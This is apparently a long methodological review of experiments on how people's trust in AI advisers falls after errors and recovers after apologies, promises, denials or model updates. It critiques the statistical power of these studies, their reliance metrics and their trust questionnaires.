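All four messages began "It seems like you have been mistrusting my recent assessments" and ended with the hope that the participant would trust the AI again. In between, the apology said "I'm sorry for any mistakes I have made," the denial said that the AI had identified everything correctly, and the promise said that the AI would do better. The model update said that the AI's performance depended on its machine learning model and added, "This model has just been updated." The fifth group received no message.

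Pareek and colleagues report how much higher final trust was with the model update than with no message, the promise or the denial, and how much higher it was with the apology than with the denial. Subtraction gives the other differences. The table shows how much higher final trust was with each message than without one, after adjustment for earlier ratings.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
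| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The two tasks agree impressively, given that different people did them. In both, the model update was significantly better than the promise, the denial and no message (p ≤ .002 for each). The apology was significantly better only than the denial (p = .022 and p = .014). Neither task showed a significant advantage for the apology over no message, although Pareek and colleagues describe it as substantially effective.

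With 30 people per group, they had little chance of finding one. A difference has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For an experiment to reach that mark in 80% of repetitions, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest difference that the shapes task could reliably detect was therefore

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.182 ≈ 0.51 points.

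That figure is not corrected for multiple comparisons. Five groups make ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, which raises the figure to about two-thirds of a point. The model update's effect exceeded that, but the apology's estimated effect was only about half as large. If an apology really adds 0.3 points, a task of this size would detect it less than 40% of the time, even without a correction. Reaching 80% would take about 87 people per group.

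Pareek and colleagues calculated beforehand that 135 people per task would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, and they recruited 150. That didn't guarantee enough people to compare an apology with no apology, which is the comparison a designer would care about most. Webb and colleagues had only 19 players in each group, so the smallest difference they could detect was about a quarter larger than in Pareek's experiment, if the ratings were equally noisy.

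Averaged over both tasks, the apology added 0.29 points (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.54) and the denial subtracted about as much. These intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so the results are suggestive at best, though they fit the result of the drone experiment.

### Did the update raise trust above its first level?

Pareek and colleagues report no test that supports their claim that the model update left people trusting the AI more than they had before the bad block. They plot each group's final trust against a dotted line marking average trust after the first block, but the significance tests in those plots compare the messages with each other, not with the line. The line is also an average over all 150 people in a task, only 30 of whom read about the update.

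The right test is a within-subject one that subtracts each of those 30 people's first rating from their last, and the researchers have the data to run it. For shapes, changes between the first and second ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.82 points. If changes from first to last varied as much, the group's average trust would have had to end about 0.3 points above its starting level for the rise to be significant.

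A real rise in trust above its starting level would not obviously be desirable. The AI was as accurate in the last block as in the first, so a return to the starting level would have matched its performance. Even people who believed in the new model had seen it perform no better than the old one had at the start.

Participants' comments help explain why the update worked so well. Several said they expected a new model to be more accurate, and one had become less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. In Lee and See's terms, people learned from the message that the fault was acute and had ended. The promise stated only an intention, and some participants doubted that a machine could keep a promise or mean it. Others found the denial deceptive because they had seen the AI get common shapes and animals wrong.

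The design allows a more ordinary explanation, however. Only the update group had to wait six seconds after the message, a delay the researchers added to make the update believable. The wait may have served as a break or made the last block feel like a fresh start. The group without a message is also an imperfect comparison, because it received neither the repair nor the remark about mistrusting the AI. A fairer control group would read a neutral message and also wait six seconds.

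Later experiments support having a system respond to its mistakes, but they don't establish whether a technical response works better than an emotional one. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), a chatbot misunderstood its user or failed to understand at all. Apologies and technical explanations both raised trust compared with no repair, and the human-like and technical approaches did not differ significantly overall. TU Dortmund gives a sample of 261 for the two researchers' journal article on this comparison. None of the chatbot's technical messages announced an update, so the result doesn't contradict Pareek and colleagues' findings.

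In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with guidance from a chat assistant. They too trusted it more when it communicated its mistakes than when it didn't try to repair trust. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* reports no difference between confidence scores, explanations of what the system can do, and user feedback after a language model got a trivia question wrong. But only 68 people took part, about 23 per strategy, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also can't show whether any of the three strategies was better than nothing, because every participant received one.

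All these messages were short and scripted. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that an open conversation gives people more evidence of an adviser's competence but also gives the adviser more ways to persuade them. An AI that argued for its denial might do better than one that only stated it.

### When somebody else has to reveal the error

Participants in Pareek and colleagues' study could judge half of the AI's answers themselves, but a patient or client often can't judge any of the advice and learns of an error only when somebody corrects it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this situation with 157 people who each played a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser.

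In half of the conditions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course choice. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or the AI flagged the problem automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Each had one interaction and rated trust only afterwards.

The overlooked error damaged trust in the adviser even though it did no lasting harm. Without an AI, average trust on a scale from 1 to 100 was 84.6 when the adviser made no error and 63.9 when the adviser made one. Ratings of the AI assistant did not differ significantly between the two situations, so participants apparently did not rate it higher for catching the mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants had little to judge the AI by, since it was always right and never showed how it reached its correction.

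Kim and colleagues describe the result as an asymmetry in which errors affect trust in the adviser but not in the AI. The evidence is again one significant result next to a non-significant one. In the conditions with an AI, the same people rated both the adviser and the assistant, so they could have tested directly whether the error changed the two ratings by different amounts, but they report no such test.

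They also found no significant sign that an AI softens the blow to the adviser. Here the size of the experiment matters even more than it did for the apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's willingness to use the adviser again was lower after an error in all three arrangements:

| Arrangement | No error | Error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asks the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
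| AI checks automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The penalty was 1.36 points smaller with automatic checking than with no AI. This is a difference between two differences, so it combines the sampling noise of four groups of 22 to 27 people. Its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 0.60. The experiment could reliably detect only a reduction of about 1.7 points or more, which is nearly as large as the whole penalty without an AI. The 1.36-point difference is also the largest of the possible gaps and was picked out after seeing the results, so it doesn't prove that automatic checking helps. Kim and colleagues rightly say that they can't rule out smaller effects.

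Random assignment justifies attributing the gap between the groups to the error, even though nobody rated the adviser beforehand. But an earlier rating would have made the comparison more precise, as it did for Pareek and colleagues, without requiring more participants.

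## Measuring whether people rely on the system when they should

Trust ratings can't show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, recorded both ratings and decisions. In their experiment, 131 people classified images with advice from a supposed AI, whose accuracy dropped sharply for a while and then recovered. Telling people beforehand to be sceptical made almost no difference to how they used the advice. The experiment also illustrates a problem with the most obvious score for reliance, which changes whenever the AI's accuracy changes, even if people behave exactly as before.

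### Two sessions and three phases

Peters and Scharlau, of Paderborn University, used two kinds of images. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types by colour, proportions and curved line. Others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday things were real photographs or AI-generated fakes. The researchers ran each version once in a laboratory, with 61 students in total, and once online, with 70 people. The three best performers received a bonus (€40 in the laboratory), so participants had a small financial incentive to avoid mistakes.

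In the first session, participants classified 216 images without help. A few days later they classified the same images with advice. No real AI was involved. A program decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, with these probabilities:

| Phase | Trials | Chance that advice was right | Expected pieces of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-violation | 72 | 90% | 7 |
| Error | 72 | 75%, then 60%, then 45% | 29 |
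| Post-recovery | 72 | 90% | 7 |

Because the program drew each piece of advice randomly and separately, the number of errors varied from person to person. In each of the 90% phases, about one person in sixteen would have seen three or fewer errors. Giving everyone the same number of errors in a shuffled order would have avoided this variation.

The design was mixed, with phase varied within subjects and instruction varied between subjects. All participants learned that the AI had done well in a validation test but could make errors. The researchers told one group to make use of the AI's classifications. They told the other group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, because human intuition is a useful guide to errors.

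Participants rated their trust and their distrust five times, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Peters and Scharlau asked about distrust separately because they think a person can feel both at once, for example when someone uses an AI but double-checks its output. The answers couldn't settle whether this is so, because the two ratings were strongly negatively correlated and participants may have treated the distrust question as the reverse of the trust question.

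### Did trust fall or rise?

Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that trust increased and distrust decreased after the advice got worse, but in the results, discussion and conclusion they report that trust fell and distrust rose.

The fall is much more likely to be right. Peters describes it again in his dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement by the research centre TRR 318. The abstract's version also appears almost word for word in a conference abstract by Peters, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, so the researchers may have carried over an old mistake.

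The published regression leaves it unclear whether trust had risen or fallen by the end of the error phase. It compares the trust rating at that point, with a weight of 2, against the two earlier ratings, with a weight of −1 each. The coefficient is +0.17, which would normally mean that trust had risen, but Peters and Scharlau interpret it as a fall. That would be correct if they had reverse-scored the answers, but they don't mention doing so. Anyone reusing the coefficient would need to check its direction against the public data first.

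Any fall in trust was delayed. The trust rating after the 75% block was not clearly different from the one before it, and the change appeared only after accuracy had dropped to 60% and then 45%. Trust then stayed below its starting level, although the advice was as good in the last phase as in the first.

### A single score and its main fault

The appropriate reliance rate is the simplest way to score people's decisions:

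appropriate reliance rate = (correct advice accepted + wrong advice rejected) / all decisions.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) found that several earlier studies used this case-by-case idea but had no agreed definition of it. Some of those studies called it appropriate trust, and Mehrotra and colleagues also noticed this confusion.

The rate works badly when accuracy changes between phases. Suppose an AI is right 80%, 20% and 80% of the time, as in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. Three invented participants would get these scores:

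| Participant | 80% accurate | 20% accurate | 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts all advice | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| B accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong advice | 84% | 66% | 84% |
| C starts and ends like B, but accepts 60% of correct and 10% of wrong advice in the middle | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A and B never change their behaviour, but their scores fall and recover as if a trust violation had changed how they behaved. C becomes much more suspicious in the middle phase, but C's score stays the same.

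The reason is easy to see from the formula. If the AI's accuracy is a, and a person accepts a share H of correct advice and a share F of wrong advice, then

appropriate reliance rate = a × H + (1 − a) × (1 − F).

For B this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 in the accurate phases and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 in between. When accuracy changes but behaviour doesn't, the score changes by the change in accuracy times (H + F − 1), so it stays constant only if H + F = 1.

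In a task with two possible answers, the rate is also the same as accuracy, because accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice both produce the right answer. According to the published counts, the Paderborn participants were right 66.5% of the time on their own and 79.3% of the time with advice. The advice was right 79.7% of the time, so someone who accepted all of it without looking at the images would have scored slightly higher than the average participant.

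*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how the rate of appropriate reliance can make a treatment look better than it is. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When most of the advice is correct, making people slightly more willing to accept all of it will raise the overall rate.

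Comparing the first and last phases is safer, since researchers usually set the system to the same accuracy in both. But at 90% accuracy, nine-tenths of the score still depends on how people respond to correct advice. A person who learned from the error phase to reject two more of the seven wrong pieces of advice in the last phase would raise their score by less than three percentage points.

A perfect score isn't always a sensible goal either. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can spot. If all the errors are random and the AI is better than the person, the best policy is to accept all its advice, although the rate still counts each accepted error as a failure. Peters adds that a person who could always tell when the AI was wrong would hardly need its help.

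### Correct advice and wrong advice, separately

The first remedy is to report H and F separately. Neither depends on how often the AI is right, so A and B would get the same pair of numbers in every phase, and C's change would be obvious.

Peters and Scharlau report these acceptance rates over the whole second session:

| Share of advice accepted | Told to use the AI | Told to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
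| Correct advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |

The sceptical instruction lowered both rates by less than two percentage points. In Peters and Scharlau's Bayesian test of overall acceptance, the data were about 14 times more probable if the instruction had no effect than if it had one. The test overstates the evidence because it treats more than 28,000 decisions from only 131 people as independent, but there is still little sign that the instruction helped.

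There is also little sign that it did harm, although the abstract describes it as worsening performance. On a scale explained below, performance improved with advice by 0.89 in the group told to use the AI and by 0.85 in the sceptical group, and the uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, matched the researchers' prediction.

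Peters and Scharlau gave the warning only before the task, so participants' own experience of the AI during the trials may have outweighed it. They mention another study in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance, possibly because it stayed in view throughout.

### Sensitivity and bias

A change in both H and F can be hard to interpret. In the middle phase, C accepted wrong advice less often but also accepted correct advice less often. C may have been better at spotting errors, or only more suspicious.

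Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Treat accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Then turn each share into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.4) = −0.25. Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and bias (c) is the general tendency to accept or reject:

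d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means a person accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

For B, d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c = −½ × (1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.51 in all three phases, which correctly indicates that nothing changed. For C in the middle phase, d′ is still 1.53 but c is +0.51, so C had become more suspicious but no better at spotting errors.

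*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. It counts a corrected error as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Readers comparing c across studies therefore need to know what each study counts as a hit.

More suspicion was the right response in C's case. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the bias that produces the most appropriate decisions is

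c = ln[(1 − a) / a] / d′.

A person who notices that an AI has got worse should shift their bias, then shift it back once the AI recovers. With d′ = 1.53, the best bias is about −0.90 when the AI is right 80% of the time and +0.90 when it is right 20% of the time. By making this shift, B could have scored 85% in the middle phase instead of 66%, without getting any better at recognising errors.

The Paderborn acceptance rates, pooled over all participants, give a d′ of about 1.18 and a c of about −0.47. Peters and Scharlau don't report these values, because their d′ measures how well people classified the images, for example as real photographs or fakes. In its announcement, TRR 318 describes their analysis as measuring a different ability, that of distinguishing correct from incorrect advice.

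The difference matters because a d′ for classification has the same fault as the appropriate reliance rate. Classification d′ was about 2.0 in the first phase, 1.3 to 1.4 in the error phase and 2.0 again in the last phase. If participants had accepted 85.5% of correct advice and 45.2% of wrong advice throughout, their overall averages, they would have classified about 82% of images correctly in the accurate phases and 73% in the error phase. With no preference for either answer, d′ would be about 1.9 and 1.2. This drop of roughly 0.6 is close to what Peters and Scharlau observed. Their results by phase are therefore compatible with participants never changing how they used the advice, even while their trust was falling.

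### An answer before the advice

Acceptance doesn't prove that advice influenced anyone, because people may have reached the same answer on their own. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer each question before they see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases in which a wrong first answer met correct advice

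relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases in which a correct first answer met wrong advice

A person who always switches gets 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance. A person who never switches gets the reverse.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features the AI had used (99% confidence interval 0.3% to 32.9%), but lower relative self-reliance than people who got no explanation (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6%). The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not they should have. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar tendency two years later.

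Both rates can be calculated from the Paderborn study if the first session counts as the first answer. Participants switched to correct advice in 5,627 of 7,585 cases (74%) and kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 2,510 of 3,835 (65%). Two of the published tables have the columns for switching and not switching reversed, and only the counts in the third table match the acceptance rates.

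These rates also include changes that had nothing to do with the advice. In 1,907 cases, participants gave a wrong answer in the first session and the AI's advice later agreed with it. They still changed to the correct answer in a third of those cases. They had practised in the meantime, and many first answers must have been guesses. Because days passed between the two answers, a switch is weak evidence that participants relied on the advice.

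Asking for both answers within the same trial removes most of this noise, but may make people less willing to change their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of deepfakes. When correct advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time, and they resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Treating the 34% as hits and the remaining 20% of wrong advice as false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling when to switch and reluctant to do so.

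The Paderborn participants switched far more often. The tasks differ too much to say why, but these participants may have switched more because they hadn't just committed themselves to an answer. Researchers could test this by asking only half the participants in an experiment for a first answer and comparing the two groups' final decisions.

Peters and Scharlau used the first session differently, subtracting each person's unaided d′ from their d′ with advice, separately for correct and wrong advice. Ideal reliance would produce a gain with correct advice and no loss with wrong advice. People gained about 1.4 to 1.5 with correct advice but lost about 0.65 with wrong advice. The sceptical group gained 0.13 less from correct advice, the only difference between the groups clearly distinguishable from zero. Because this method separates correct from wrong advice, a change in the AI's accuracy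 doesn't distort the results as it does the overall d′.

### How many trials each measure needs

All these measures depend on how often people receive wrong advice, which is rare in a phase when the system works well. First-answer designs lose even more cases because they use only those in which the person and the system disagree. The table shows how many cases each person contributes per phase, assuming a task with two answers that people get right two-thirds of the time on their own.

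| Phase | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Wrong first answer, correct advice | Correct first answer, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials, 80% accurate | 8 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 trials, 20% accurate | 2 | 8 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 72 trials, 90% accurate | 65 | 7 | 22 | 5 |
| 72 trials, 60% accurate | 43 | 29 | 14 | 19 |

**Acceptance rates.** If a person receives two pieces of wrong advice, their F can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Estimating it with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes about 24 pieces of wrong advice, which means 120 trials if the system is 80% accurate or 240 if it is 90% accurate.

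Group averages are more practical, because a few cases per person still give an unbiased average. But they aren't very precise. Suppose each person in two groups of 30 gets two pieces of wrong advice before the violation and two after recovery, and people accept about 40% of them. Each average has a standard error of at least √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 6.3 percentage points. The phase-by-group interaction combines four of these averages, so its standard error is twice as large, about 12.6 points. The experiment could reliably detect only an interaction of about 35 points (2.8 × 12.6) or more.

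**Sensitivity and bias.** Estimating one person's d′ with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 50 pieces of correct advice and 50 of wrong advice in each phase. With fewer, people often accept all or none of the correct advice, or all or none of the wrong advice, and the z-score of 0% or 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends pooling several items and applying a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of opportunities.

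The correction makes the calculation possible but can create a false change between phases. Participant A accepts everything and so shows no ability to tell correct from wrong advice. In a ten-trial phase with 80% accuracy, the corrected shares are 8.5/9 for correct advice and 2.5/3 for wrong advice, which give a d′ of +0.63. At 20% accuracy the two shares swap, and d′ becomes −0.63. A person who accepted all the advice without looking at it would appear to lose sensitivity during the error phase and then regain it.

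Researchers can avoid most of this by fitting one model to everybody's decisions. In Peters and Scharlau's model, each person's d′ comes from a distribution shared by their group, which pulls estimates based on little data towards the group average. The data must still contain enough errors to estimate that average well.

First-answer rates need the longest phases. A person whose first answers are right two-thirds of the time must receive about 36 pieces of wrong advice to produce 24 usable cases for relative self-reliance, which takes about 360 trials if the system is 90% accurate. In a ten-trial phase with two system errors, one such person in nine would get both of those questions wrong on the first answer and have no score.

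### What people do at different levels of trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used a first-answer design to connect people's decisions with the trust they had just reported. Non-experts answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct solution and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

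Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust increased reliance, as expected, but it was a poor guide to which advice to accept.

Across the three versions of the study, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated it from the average switching rate at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so one person's rating is unlikely to predict their next decision that well. The averages also mix changes within a person with differences between trusting and distrustful people.

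The researchers then tried to correct people's reliance. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its recommendation, and when trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. At low trust, supporting explanations reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%. At high trust, counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Showing the explanations all the time helped less. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance at high trust, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help at low trust.

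Srinivasan and Thomason add the share of correct advice rejected to the share of wrong advice accepted and call the sum total inappropriate reliance. The sum can reach 200%, so it isn't a percentage of decisions. It is useful for experiments with phases because someone who always accepts or always rejects the AI's advice scores 100%, however accurate the AI is. When people worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, adapting its explanations to their trust lowered this score from 83.5% to 68.2% at moments of low or high trust. That doesn't prove that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, because the sum also depends on bias. For someone whose sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.53, moving bias (c) from 0.90 to 0.51 lowers the sum from about 60% to 50%.

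Two problems make the size of these effects uncertain. People could not answer until 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared, and no low-trust group had to wait that long without one, so the wait may account for part of the effect. Pareek and colleagues' model update had the same weakness. The comparison at low trust is also no longer fully random, because the explanations can change people's trust and therefore who is still in the low-trust group a few problems later.

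There were also few usable cases per person. With 30 problems each, a non-expert would get wrong advice after a correct first answer only about six times, spread over all levels of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason found that averages for individual people were very noisy, so they pooled decisions across people. People who were often distrustful therefore counted more in the low-trust results than people who rarely were.

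### Reliance measured in coins

When a task offers no single piece of advice to accept or reject, researchers can measure other behavior. Driving simulators can record where people look and when they take over the controls, and investment games can record how much money people risk. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) gave 132 students 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds. A chatbot called Tobi, secretly operated by a researcher, recommended digital artworks, and students decided how many coins to invest. The researchers arranged for losses in rounds 4 and 6. After each result, students rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10.

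| Round | Result | Coins staked before the result | Trust after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Loss | 76.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | Gain | 71.0 | 7.3 |
| 6 | Loss | 73.9 | 5.5 |
| 7 | Gain | 79.3 | 7.1 |

Each trust rating has to be compared with the stake in the next round, because students staked their coins before they knew the result. The loss in round 4, the first, could affect the rating in that round but no stake before round 5. It lowered trust by a quarter from 8.2, the rating after round 3, but lowered the next stake by only 7%.

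After the second loss, trust fell from 7.3 to 5.5, but the average stake rose in round 7 to its highest recorded level. Mou and colleagues suggest that students staked everything because it was the last round. Some may also have wanted to win back what they had lost. A stake reflects people's attitude to risk and their position in the game as well as their reliance on the adviser. Adding rounds without announcing how many would remove the last-round effect.

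The stakes also can't show whether students relied on Tobi when they should, because students had no information in advance about which recommendations would fail. If gains and losses were always 30%, as in the sample script, staking all 100 coins every time was the most profitable choice, for a total profit of 90 coins. Staking less after a loss would then have been a mistake, even though it looks like sensible caution.

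Tobi addressed students in one group as a friend and those in the other as "master." Students in the friend group staked more at first (76.0 coins against 65.7, p = .015), but their first trust ratings were no higher (7.3 against 7.6). After the first loss, trust fell less in the friend group (1.5 points against 2.6, p = .021), while the drop in stakes did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .299).

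Mou and colleagues write in their abstract that the friend was better at repairing trust, and cite the students' relatively stable investments. But their test found no significant difference in recovery, in either coins or ratings.

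## Whether a trust questionnaire can be used again after a failure

Trust ratings can be compared across phases only if the questionnaire measures the same thing each time. The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on AI consists of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable," and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system." Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust ratings were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12, while others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust.

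### One score or two

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested which scoring is right for AI in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video.

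The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed number of underlying attitudes, or factors, reproduces the correlations between people's answers.

| Measure of fit | Usual standard | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | at least .95 | .887 | .952 |
| SRMR | at most .08 | .085 | .051 |
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |

The single-factor model missed the standard on all three measures of fit. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted much better, although its RMSEA was still well outside the standard.

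Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70 across answers about good and bad systems, partly because a system's quality affects both scores. Removing that effect, using the published means and standard deviations, leaves a correlation of about −.46 among people who watched the same video. Many of them must have had little trust and little distrust in a system, or some of both.

On average, though, the two scores moved by almost the same amount, so a single averaged score would not have been misleading about these videos. Trust was 2.57 points lower for the failing chatbot than for the good one, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05.

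It could mislead in an experiment where an error affects trust and distrust differently. In this invented example, two groups start with the same ratings:

| | Trust | Distrust | Average of all 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups before the error | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.65 |
| Group A after the error | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.25 |
| Group B after the error | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.25 |

For Group A, the last figure is (7 × 3.0 + 5 × (8 − 2.0)) / 12 = 4.25. Its trust fell by 2.4 points and its distrust did not change. In Group B, trust fell by 1.4 points and distrust rose by the same amount. The averaged score falls by 1.4 in both groups, so it would not show that only Group B had become suspicious.

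The two factors may result partly from how the items are worded. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, point out that negatively worded items often form a separate factor because people answer them differently, regardless of topic. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could explain their result, but still advise strongly against a single score. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors and raised the same doubt, but they consider the averaged score fit for use.

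Three-phase experiments could help show whether trust and distrust scores differ only because of how the statements are worded. If somebody always gives low ratings to negative statements, subtracting one phase's score from another's removes most of the effect of that habit. If an apology reliably lowered distrust more than it raised trust, the difference would be hard to explain by wording alone. Reporting both scores loses no information, since anyone who prefers the average can calculate it from them.

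### When the same answer means something different

People can change how they use a rating scale even if the thing they are rating stays the same. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of a person who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then at 5 after the worse pain of a kidney stone, although the chronic pain had not changed. A frightening error by a robot might similarly shift people's standards for trust.

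A factor model makes the problem precise. For each item,

average answer = intercept + loading × trust.

The loading is how strongly the answer to a question depends on trust, and the intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on it. If both stay the same, which is called measurement invariance, a change in the average answer equals the loading times the change in trust. If the intercept changes, answers change even if trust doesn't.

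The Jian questionnaire includes the statement "I am familiar with the system." Ratings of this item are likely to rise even if trust doesn't, because people become more familiar with a system by using it, including while it fails. If the ratings rose by two points between the first phase and the last, the trust score, an average of seven trust items, would rise by 2/7 ≈ 0.29 points with no change in trust. That is as large as the average effect of the apology in Pareek and colleagues' image classification experiment. McGrath and colleagues found that the familiarity item had the weakest correlation with the rest of the questionnaire, between .33 and .39.

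Researchers test for invariance by fitting one factor model to both phases and adding restrictions step by step:

1. The same items belong to the same factors in both phases (configural invariance).
2. Each item also has the same loading in both phases (metric invariance).
3. Each item also has the same intercept in both phases (scalar invariance).

A restriction fails if it makes the model fit much worse. *Cross-lagged associations among family-supportive supervisory behaviors, leader–member exchange, and work engagement* uses a common rule that allows CFI to fall by up to .01 and RMSEA to rise by up to .015 at each step. Comparing average trust before and after an error requires passing all three steps, though researchers can sometimes let a few items differ.

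Tests of measurement invariance are rare in psychology generally. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) examined 929 comparisons between groups or points in time and found that only 4% had come with a test. They then ran 174 tests themselves. Scalar invariance held in only 26%, and 58% failed completely. Studies that repeat a questionnaire many times do little better. In *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies*, Vogelsmeier, Jongerling and Maassen (2024) surveyed researchers who run such studies and found that they had tested 4 of 26 multi-item measures. None of the four was fully invariant.

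Research on trust in AI seems to have the same gap. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports tests of a new trust scale across nationalities and genders, but these can't show whether an error changes how people answer. Scharowski and colleagues report no invariance test, although their 1,485 responses about systems that worked and 1,485 about systems that failed could show whether the items work the same way for both.

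Most phase experiments have too few participants for the test. Scharowski and colleagues planned their sample with a rule of thumb of 20 observations for each parameter the model estimates. The two-factor model has 37 parameters: 12 loadings, 12 intercepts, 12 error variances and one correlation. It would need about 740 people for even a single phase, and Pareek and colleagues had 300.

A mixed design gives some protection. If an error lowers an item's intercept by half a point in both the apology group and the comparison group, the half-point cancels out when researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. The phase-by-group interaction is then still correct, even though the measured fall in trust within each group is not. This protection fails if the apology itself changes how people understand the items.

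*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes another remedy, from a 1979 study of training by Howard and colleagues. After the training, participants rated both what they were like now and what they had been like before it, so that both ratings used the same standard. Participants in a trust experiment could likewise rate their earlier trust again after the error. But they would then know how the system had failed, and might remember having been more doubtful than they were.

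### How much trust came back

Many researchers summarise trust repair as the percentage of lost trust that people regained:

recovery = (trust after repair − trust after failure) / (trust before failure − trust after failure).

The table shows how Naderi and colleagues calculated 44% and 38% for their apologising robot, which had failed to bring building blocks in one task and miscounted bricks in the other. The trust scale ran from 0 to 100.

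| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering material | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 8.6 / 19.5 = 44% |
| Gathering information | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 7.7 / 20.1 = 38% |

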